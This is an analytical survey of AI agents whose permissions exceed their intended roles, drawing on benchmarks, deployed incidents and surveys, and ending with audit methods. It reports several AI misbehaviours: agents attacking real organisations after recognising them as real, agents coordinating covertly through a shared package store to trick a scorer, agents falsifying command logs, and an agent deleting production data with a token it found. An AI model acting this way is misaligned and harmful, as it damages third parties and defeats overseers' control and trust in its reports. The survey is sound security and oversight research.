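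In the model and tier comparisons, orchestrators consulted an average of 2.58 of the four subagents. If they had chosen at random, each subagent would have been included in 64.5% of tasks (2.58 / 4), which is close to the risky subagent's figures under true labels. True labels did little to keep work away from the risky subagent, which is unsurprising because its goal was private. Altered labels raised its share by about 15 percentage points.

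Mao and colleagues also report a much larger effect. With the family labels reversed, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9% with true labels. This is hard to interpret because the risky subagent received work in 62.3% of tasks even with true labels, so "obtained" must mean something narrower than giving that subagent work.

They attribute the shifts to the labels alone, since a label can change while the model behind it stays the same. But in their three side-by-side examples, the set of models changes along with the label, and in two of them the risky subagent also has a different place in the roster. Each scenario has 63 versions, one for every combination of seven kinds of roster, three risky goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult, so the design cannot also pair every label with every set of models. Some of the 15 points may therefore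 come from the models or their order.

### When the evidence contradicts the choice

When evidence contradicted the risky subagent's recommendation, the orchestrator still adopted the recommendation or let that subagent act in 72.0% of runs, averaged over the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% for MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode. These percentages cover only runs with such a contradiction. Among all valid runs, Mao and colleagues list 760, or 2.7%, in which authority persisted after a contradiction.

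Labels explain only part of this persistence. Even with true model names, orchestrators adopted the risky response in 58.0% of tasks after contradicting evidence had arrived. Swapping the names raised this to 69.9%. Reluctance to change an earlier choice therefore seems to matter more than the labels, although the paper's title attributes the problem to identity.

Consulting more subagents helped only to a limited extent. When orchestrators had to consult all four, they adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where some subagent gave it, compared with 63.8% when they could choose how many to ask. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. When orchestrators consulted all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks with a dangerous recommendation but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

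The risk spread far less often when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it did so afterwards (56.5%). When a dangerous action was completed, the damage remained at the end of the run in 96.1% of cases. The runs being compared also differed in other ways, but it is plausible that a check after a deletion comes too late.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three agent programs, though harm at the end of the run rose slightly in two of them. Forcing a check before any file change improved most scores in OpenCode and Pi but worsened most in OpenClaw, where safer responses often failed to reach the orchestrator. The third defence kept the labels and proved they were genuine. Final harm rose in all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point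 scale in OpenCode but by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Proof of a subagent's identity doesn't show that the subagent should have the work, and it may make an orchestrator less careful.

The findings about labels come from this study alone, and every task in it includes a subagent with a harmful goal, which is presumably rare in ordinary teams. Experts rescored 96 runs and, in 92.7% of them, agreed with the judging model on whether a risky subagent had kept its authority despite a contradiction.

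### Routing work to the agent entitled to do it

In TrustFork, an orchestrator could give the work to any of the four subagents. Companies more often give each agent its own permissions, so that only certain agents can do a given step. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this arrangement, EntCollabBench, which simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources and engineering. Each agent sees only its own tools and has its own access token for each system, and the server rejects calls without a valid token.

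The company has no central orchestrator. A task starts with one named agent, which does its part and hands the rest to colleagues, who can also hand work on. Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing company records, such as incident reports or program code, and 100 ask finance, legal and procurement agents to apply written policies. Yu and colleagues say that agents must work out for themselves whose job each step is, but their printed examples often name the colleague to ask, so the routing in those tasks was easier than they describe.

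DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the twelve models, completing 62.00% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 57.33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.67%, and the other nine each completed less than 50%. Longer tasks were harder. On 40 multi-stage workflow tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78.33% of the stages but only 50.00% of the whole tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 41.67% of the stages but only 5.00% of the whole tasks.

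Individual agents did much better than the team. On single-stage tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents performed their own parts correctly 87.93% of the time on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is routing and handing over work. The gap alone doesn't establish this. If a task needs four agents and each independently succeeds 88% of the time, the team will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.88^4).

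The results for the agent that maintains help articles are better evidence. Across models, it passed 64.4% of the time when it started the task, but 34.4% when the human resources agent started it. Its permissions were the same in both cases. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the case studies also show earlier agents forgetting to hand over the work, leaving out the article's text, or trying to update the article themselves.

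In one of these cases, involving Qwen3.5-122B, an agent had to send an email, create a calendar event and pass an article update to the specialist. It completed the first two tasks, then attempted the update itself without the necessary tools, so the article didn't change. P was correct because the update wasn't part of that agent's role, and the agent should have passed it on. An auditor who saw the failed attempt might wrongly report a missing permission and grant it.

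In another case, permissions did not stop the mistake. The developer and the tester work in the same code-hosting system, and the developer created a checklist file that the tester was supposed to create. The developer then handed that step to the tester, which failed because the file already existed. This scope violation came to light only because the tester also tried to create the file. Yu and colleagues describe such failures through examples and don't count how often each kind occurred. The tasks are also generated from templates, so the success rates are weak evidence about any real company.

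### Requests that arrive already approved

When one agent hands work to another, it may say that somebody has approved the work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested how such a claim affects the receiving agent. A planner turned a request into steps, and an executor received them either as an ordinary message or with an instruction stating that the planner had validated and approved the task. The 30 requests were harmful but worded as routine office or technical work. Each ran three times, and a language model judged whether the executor complied.

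| Executor | Ordinary message | Marked as approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

Approval seems to have made two models more compliant and one less compliant, but none of these differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a further test, where the same model was both planner and executor, approval raised compliance by 18 to 23 points for the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and these differences are significant after correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 again became less compliant, though not significantly.

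The wording of the executor's instructions had a larger effect. Telling the executor to evaluate the task independently lowered compliance from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues infer that the risk comes from the sentence about approval, but a neutral instruction that didn't mention approval raised GPT's compliance to 70.0%. For that model, the improvement therefore came from the request to evaluate. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the sceptical wording would block.

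A planner that refuses bad requests offers some protection, but an executor shouldn't treat every request the planner accepts as safe. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, the GPT executor complied in 6.3% of cases where the planner had refused and in 78.6% of cases where the planner had produced steps.

The executors had no tools or permissions, so the experiment measured their compliance, not the effects they could have caused. Measured compliance was noticeably lower when other models judged the same outputs. The percentages are therefore rough, and most come from small, older models.

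Reid and colleagues recommend that agents never treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation. In their framework, the system checks current authority at every privileged action, and agents verify it again after a handover, delay or retry. Approvals would then have to be recorded where software can look them up, rather than only stated in a message.

### Recording the assignment in each run

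Suppose the release team's operators have fixed its permissions, so that P equals D for every agent. In one release, the orchestrator assigns the work as follows.

| Agent | Role by design | Assignment in this run | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | read code, write branch, run tests | Make the change and confirm that it is safe | read code, write branch, run tests |
| Reviewer | read code, run tests, approve merge | Approve the merge, because the coder has confirmed that the change is safe | approve merge |

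The static table shows no mismatch, and the log contains no scope violations. The log also matches this run's assignments, since the reviewer did what the orchestrator asked. But only the agent that wrote the change checked it.

The run's assignments didn't match the designed roles, so an auditor needs a record of both. Comparing the log with the design would show that the reviewer neither read the code nor ran the tests, but the log would look the same if the orchestrator had asked for a full review and the reviewer had skipped it. The assignment record shows that the orchestrator caused the problem, so replacing the reviewer wouldn't fix it.

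For each handover, the record should include the text of the request and the tools and files that came with it. If the orchestrator chose from a roster, the auditor also needs the label the orchestrator saw and the model that actually ran, which TrustFork stores separately for every task. The record should also include times, so the auditor can tell whether a check finished before the action it was meant to cover, and when each assignment ended. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its subagents keep running, still holding permissions for work that nobody is directing.

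## Incidents, logs and surveys from deployed systems

Experimenters know what they assigned to each agent, but people investigating an incident in a deployed system have to reconstruct D from settings, prompts and what people remember intending. Most of the evidence on the five cases comes from the organisations involved, which know the details best but have reputations to protect. Only the OpenAI case involves many agents working together. In the other four, a single agent could do more than somebody had intended.

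### A triage agent and a release pipeline

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers download from public software registries. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account, describes a workflow its developers set up in December 2025, in which Anthropic's model Claude read and sorted each new issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Claude's GitHub permissions suited this role, since it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. But it could also run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for it to read.

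Another workflow published a new version of Cline every night and had access to the secrets needed to do so. The two workflows had separate permissions but shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later runs. GitHub makes this cache available to every workflow in a repository, whether or not the workflow is set up to use it. An outsider who took control of the triage agent could use the cache to interfere with the release workflow and obtain the secrets. In effect, the triage agent could therefore publish software to Cline's users.

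Cline's developers had not checked whether the triage agent's narrow GitHub permissions kept it away from releases. Comparing its permissions with its role would have revealed only one excess, its shell access. An auditor would have had to list everything the triage and release workflows shared, including storage, to find the route to the publishing secrets. A graph of which agents act on each other's requests would have missed this route, because the triage agent never made a request to the release workflow.

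In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Khan notes that the credentials for Cline's nightly releases gave the same access as those for production releases, because of how the registries issue credentials. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February.

Staff then removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. For npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work listed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed one. On 17 February, an unauthorised party used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program. The altered version remained current for about eight hours, and Rizwan reports that it contained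 no malicious code.

Testing the old token would have shown that it still worked. Cline now requires a check of the actual credential whenever staff replace one, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

### Test agents on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure of isolation and instructions rather than a wrong division of roles. The company tests its models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the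 environments.

The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. In effect, the isolation was supposed to define D, since an agent that can reach only simulated machines can attack only those. When the isolation failed, the agents had no separate list of targets to compare with what they found. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it continued.
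- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get into more of that company's systems. Early in the run, it had noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
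- An internal research model broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the open connection, which the models did not create, but fits Opus 4.7's conduct less well, because the model continued after recognising that the target was real.

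Somebody could have exposed the mismatch before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic lists such a check of all access paths, and monitoring the logs during the tests, among the measures that could have helped. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, a statement of scope sharply reduced overstepping, which supports this view.

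Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. This is the rate of break-ins, not of mismatches between permissions and roles. Claude could have obtained internet access in all the reviewed runs, so the excess permission may have been present in many runs where nothing happened. The rate is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its released models.

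The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had detected the intrusion. Lists of known incidents therefore probably omit many that nobody has looked for.

### Isolated agents with a shared package store

OpenAI's problem arose in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. On 8 July 2026, the company began experiments with tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal store of packages, so that they would not need the public internet.

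METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

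This was also mainly a failure of isolation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so D included no messages to other agents. But the permission to install packages also let an agent leave text in Artifactory where others could find it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents had already exchanged notes this way in May, using a credential it had given them all for installing packages. The agents didn't need to exploit any vulnerability, so these notes were scope violations.

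The agents reached the internet by a different route, exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. These actions were outside P, so the enforcement had failed. Comparing P with D could have caught the messages but not the flaws. The two problems were connected because agents that got onto the internet in late May relied partly on information from the message board.

OpenAI had assumed that separate sandboxes kept the agents apart. An auditor could have tested this by leaving a file in Artifactory from one sandbox and looking for it from another, and would have had to repeat the test after each repair. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

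According to METR, the new method needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. So an agent could have had only the permissions its task required and still contacted the others. Separate credentials would have helped investigators identify which agent wrote each message, but they wouldn't have isolated the agents.

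People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. An internal team observed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a test that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Monitoring had supplied evidence about U, but an alert only helps if the person who receives it knows the agents are supposed to be isolated and has the authority to stop them.

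The agents also divided work in a way that nobody at OpenAI had designed. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], became an orchestrator, a role that would not have appeared in a table drawn up before the test. It sent out hundreds of assignments, an estimated 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Other agents passed parts of these assignments on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

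Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent, quoted in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, acknowledged this in its reasoning but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Kanchi, who cites some of these incidents, ran an experiment in which agents also had clear assignments and gained from exceeding them.

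The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but they mean an auditor can't take U from a log the agent can influence.

METR's numbers are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were too long and numerous for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

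### Credentials broader than their purpose

In December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused it. According to Gizmodo, unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro, working autonomously, had deleted and recreated the environment it was having trouble with, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that, according to the same sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers.

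Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the fault to "a misconfigured role" (a set of permissions in its access-control system) and calls the incident user error rather than AI error. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

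The two accounts agree that there was an excess permission but differ on who was to blame, and Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did. Amazon is right that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, but the mismatch is no less relevant to agents. An agent acting with an engineer's credentials may, on its first day, use a powerful permission that the engineer has held for years and never used.

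The engineer's role had broader permissions than people at Amazon had assumed. Someone could have discovered this by comparing the role's permissions with the task before Kiro started work. This is the only one of the five cases in which that check alone would probably have been enough. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems but, as The Stack points out, it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

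A case at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, is better documented because both sides have described it. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When some credentials didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

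The agent used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as "account-scoped", meaning it covered the whole account rather than one service or kind of action.

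Two assumptions had gone unchecked. The first was Crane's belief that the token could do only what he had created it for. He could have tested this by using it to try to delete an empty volume in a disposable project. The second was that an agent with a staging task had only staging credentials. Nobody had given the agent this token, so it would not have appeared on a list of the agent's granted tools and credentials. An auditor would have had to search every file the agent could read, because an agent's permissions in practice include whatever it can do with the credentials it can find.

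Some of Crane's claims need qualification. He wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, but a June 2026 version of Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token with different scopes. He also wrote before Railway recovered the data. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and Crane presents this statement as a confession. But the model produced it after the event, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Railway confirms both the token's reach and the deletion, so neither depends on the agent's statement.

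Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours so users can restore them. Its dashboard already had this delay, but the API the agent used did not. The delay limits the damage from an excess permission but does not remove the permission.

### What users report

Case reports describe single events, so they can't show which kinds of mismatch are common. *Babysitting AI Agents* covers 163,487 posts made in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected. It extracted 6,623 separate descriptions of failures from these posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

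Three categories are close to the mismatches between roles and permissions:

| Category | What the agent did | Descriptions | Share of the 6,623 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Took actions outside the intended scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Role boundary violation | Acted outside its intended role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Went beyond the user's authorisation in delegating to subagents, for instance by giving them excessive permissions | 42 | 0.6% |

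Together they make up 592 descriptions, or 8.9%. These percentages, like the 1.5% that Cemri and colleagues found, are shares of failures, so the 7.5% doesn't measure how often agents exceed their scope across all tasks.

About 2.7% of all the posts (4,367 of 163,487) described a failure, but that is not the rate at which tasks fail either. One post can concern many tasks or none, and people who had no trouble have less reason to write. The model that sorted the posts was also set to avoid false alarms. In a check against 95 posts labelled by people, its precision averaged 95% across the categories, but it found only 66% of the cases.

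The researchers tested whether the Reddit figures reflect how common failures are by asking 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and say whether each kind of failure had happened to them. The categories' ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking among these users (a coefficient of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, exposing private information accounts for 163 descriptions on Reddit, but only 1 of the 14 people asked about it had experienced it. Agents that give in to the user despite contrary evidence account for 90 descriptions, but 15 of the 17 people asked had experienced this.

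The same users rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. This matters most for the delegation category, because users can complain about a subagent's excessive permissions only after discovering them. The 0.6% figure is therefore poor evidence that orchestrators rarely grant too much access.

### Vendors' logs and surveys

Security companies have published data from inside organisations, where they can count permissions that users never see. Help Net Security has reported on three of these studies. Arrakis Security analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026 (*Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*). Delinea surveyed employees and IT and security leaders (*AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*).

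All three companies benefit if readers conclude that agents have too much access. Arrakis sells security to the kind of organisation it studied. 1Password manages passwords and other credentials, and is building a service that issues credentials to agents. Delinea sells software that controls who can access what. Their figures may still be accurate, but each company chose which questions to ask and which results to publish.

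| Company | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | 76% had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days | Enabled agents |
| Arrakis | 82% had at least one "exposure" | Agents examined |
| 1Password | About 40% have agents that reach data outside their approval | Organisations, as reported by staff |
| 1Password | 33% report a security incident at their company tied to non-human accounts with too many permissions | Developers who use agents |
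| Delinea | 99.7% have a formal policy on what data AI tools may access | Organisations, as reported by leaders |
| Delinea | About 51% check access against the policy in real time | Organisations |
| Delinea | 42% have no automatic way to remove access when a session ends | Organisations, as reported by leaders |
| Delinea | 36% can always trace access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it | IT respondents |

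The figures on dormant agents are the most relevant to roles, because an agent that nobody needs any more has an empty assigned set, and every permission it still holds is excess. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 days without a run doesn't show that an agent has no role. The 44% that had not run for 180 days are more likely to have none, though operators may keep some of them for emergencies. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if they received an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says that nobody removes dormant agents' access because in most companies nobody owns them.

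The 82% figure is a weak measure of whether permissions match roles, because most of it could come from one missing safeguard that an agent with perfectly matched permissions could also lack. Arrakis found that 70% of agents connected to at least one sensitive service, and that 99.4% of those had no verified safeguard against data leaks on that connection. If each such connection counts as an exposure, these agents alone make up about 70% of all agents (0.70 × 0.994). The article also mentions excessive permissions as a type of exposure but gives no percentage for it.

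Arrakis also found agents that could pass a task to a second agent, which ran under its own credentials. The first agent could then receive results it had no permission to produce, without gaining any new permissions. This confirms that an agent's effective reach can exceed its own permissions in ordinary companies, not only in test environments. However, the article doesn't report how many agents could do this, or whether any second agent served a request it should have refused.

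1Password's respondents described agents with too much access and agents with too little. An IT manager said that an agent with overly broad permissions had taken data from the wrong system, which made some reports inaccurate. A network administrator described a major outage caused by an agent relying on an expired credential, which left it without access it needed. The outage took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

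Delinea's results suggest one reason why written limits and actual permissions differ. Nearly every organisation had a policy, but only about half checked access against it in real time. Fewer than one in five detected their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening. IT leaders also reported limiting an agent to the permissions of the person who launches it. An employee may have collected those permissions over many years and several jobs, so the agent starts with access unrelated to its task, as a subagent does when it inherits its parent's tools.

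### Why these figures are not failure rates

These sources can't give a failure rate per deployment, which would require a known number of deployed agents, a fixed observation period, and a single definition of failure. The incident reports cover failures but not comparable systems that had none, and there is no count of the deployments that the Reddit posts are drawn from. Arrakis counted agents, but it recorded weaknesses in their setup rather than failures, and only at companies that were already its customers.

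The surveys count people and organisations, and the difference from a rate per agent can be very large. Take 1Password's finding that 33% of developers who use agents report an incident at their company. Suppose, generously, that this means 33% of companies have had one, that agents caused all of the incidents, that every company has the same number of agents, and that each agent has the same independent chance of causing an incident. If n is the number of agents and p is that chance, then

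1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.33

With 10 agents per company, p is about 3.9%. With 100 agents it is about 0.4%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.04%. The survey answer therefore fits rates that differ by a factor of about 100, depending on the number of agents per company, which the article doesn't give. The assumptions behind these estimates are also doubtful, because several respondents may work for the same company and report the same incident, and because "non-human identities" include ordinary scripts and service accounts as well as agents.

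## Comparing granted permissions with intended roles before deployment

In most of those incidents, people noticed the mismatch only after an agent had done something unwanted, although small tests, such as trying out a token, would have revealed several of these mismatches earlier. An audit before deployment runs such tests for every agent and every action. *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, treats the pre-deployment audit as a separate stage because the auditor has only the plan and the agents' configuration, with no logs of real work yet.

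### An audit in seven steps

1. List every agent and every credential it can use, including any in files it can read. Note which agents share a credential.
2. Write each role as a list of allowed actions and a list of forbidden ones, without looking at the current settings. This gives D.
3. Work out which permissions are in force for each agent after all defaults, inheritance and session settings. This gives P.
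4. Add each agent's effective reach, through agents that act on its requests and through shared storage.
5. Compare P with D, and compare each agent's effective reach with its forbidden actions.
6. Try every action with every agent's credentials and record what the software allows.
7. Correct the permissions and run the tests again. Repeat the audit whenever a tool, credential, role or setting changes.

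A list of forbidden actions is useful even though an agent shouldn't do anything outside its allowed list, because it separates the actions the designers decided against from those nobody thought of. Writing both lists forces someone to decide whether to allow each action. If the release team's designers had had to put "approve merge" on one of the coder's two lists, they would probably have noticed that the review depends on that choice.

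Each agent needs its own lists of intended and granted permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that coding agents currently tend to apply one policy to a whole task, and a single policy can't give two agents different authority.

The lists also need enough detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which designers should define least privilege. Here they are for the deployer's permission to read secrets:

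| Level | What the designers have to decide |
|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Whether the deployer has a tool for reading secrets |
| Invocation | Whether it may use the tool at any time or only after an approved merge |
| Argument | Which secrets it may read |
| Data | How much of each secret enters the model's context |
| Delegation | Whether it may pass the tool to a subagent |

Reading an agent's configuration files isn't enough to establish its permissions, because a misspelled field or a session setting can make them differ from what the files appear to grant. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authority agents keep after they have used it, suggests reconstructing permissions from active tokens, the current state of the policy software, delegated credentials and cached sessions. It also advises auditors of real systems to test both the permissions an agent was granted and those it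 can reach through other agents.

The reconstruction can still be wrong, as Cline's staff found after relying on a management page, so the auditor also has to try the actions. A script should make these attempts, because a model may decline to try a forbidden action, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the software blocked it. The script should call the service both directly with each credential and through the agent's tools, since an agent with a shell may be able to bypass its tool list.

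The tests need harmless targets, such as a disposable branch, an empty server and a dummy secret. They also need controls, because the coder's attempt to deploy could fail for a reason unrelated to permissions, such as the test server being switched off. The auditor should count the failure as a refusal only after the same call succeeds with the deployer's credentials.

### Testing the release team

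The release team has four agents and six actions, so there are 24 agent-action pairs. According to the roles, the software should allow 10 and refuse 14. With the permissions as first granted, the tests give these results:

| Agent | Read code | Write branch | Run tests | Approve merge | Deploy | Read secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed |
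| Coder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Reviewer | Allowed | Refused | Wrongly refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Deployer | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The software correctly allows 9 pairs, correctly refuses 8, wrongly allows 6 and wrongly refuses 1. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately, because an operator could eliminate all wrongly allowed actions by refusing everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly recommends counting false denials as well as prevented attacks when judging least-privilege software.

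Some mismatches between permissions and roles can't be fixed by changing the grants. Suppose a coder agent and a reviewer agent share one key, but only the coder should write to a branch and only the reviewer should approve a merge. The key either allows both agents to take an action or refuses both, so each of these permissions will be wrong for one agent. At least two errors will remain until each agent has its own credential.

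Once each agent has its own credential and the operators have corrected the seven errors, a second run should allow exactly 10 pairs and refuse 14. The matrix doesn't cover requests between agents. There are 12 ways for one agent to send a request to another, and the auditor should test those that could lead to a forbidden action. For example, the coder could ask the deployer to put an unapproved change on the empty server. If the deployer's model decides whether to comply, one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse, so the auditor should repeat this test many times.

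Later changes can undo the corrections. If the operators add a seventh action, such as restoring the previous release, the matrix grows to 28 pairs and someone has to decide the four new ones. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) mentions Margrave, an older tool for analysing access policies. Margrave supports change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy to find requests that would get different decisions. This comparison would pick up the new action, but not an old error in both versions.

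A script can easily run thousands of these tests, so most of the work in a large system is writing D. The release team's designers could write theirs from memory. If nobody can do that, the auditor can calculate what a role needs from its planned tasks, have a language model write the policy, or look at which permissions agents used in earlier runs.

### Calculating permissions from planned tasks

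An auditor can't tell from a phrase such as "manages the team's calendar" which permissions a calendar service will require. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from the tool calls an agent plans to make. It relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. Services that use OAuth divide access into scopes, each covering a set of methods (single operations such as reading a message).

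MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy. It puts one scope below another if the second allows every method that the first allows. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more methods than the one for reading events, though its name sounds narrower. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't allow every method that `Mail.Read` allows, despite their names.

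The next step is to choose the scopes. Combining the narrowest scope for each planned call can grant too much access when several scopes allow the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Suppose an agent has to make two calls. Scope X allows the first call and two other methods, scope Y allows the second call and three others, and scope Z allows both calls and three others. If the extra methods are all different, X and Y together allow seven methods, whereas Z alone allows five.

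MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

under the condition that, for every planned call, at least one chosen scope allows it. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows. In the example, X and Y cost 3 + 4 = 7 and Z costs 5, so the solver chooses Z.

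If this cost is simply the number of methods, the solver can allow more methods than necessary. Suppose instead that X and Y each allow their own call and the same two extra methods, and Z allows all four of these methods plus one more. X and Y together allow four methods, but their costs add up to 6 because the two shared methods are counted twice. The solver would choose Z, which costs 5 and allows one unnecessary method. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model.

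To test the method, Zhu and colleagues collected the methods and scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and had a language model write user requests for them. Other models then had to choose the minimal permissions, given the planned calls and the list of scopes. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases and the open models in 20% to 34%. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the type of request. The comparison treats MiniScope's solution as correct, so it measures how well models solve this optimisation problem, not how well either approach fits permissions to a role.

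The method is also useful for auditing existing products. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors with the minimum each connector's tools needed. Six connectors requested more than they needed.
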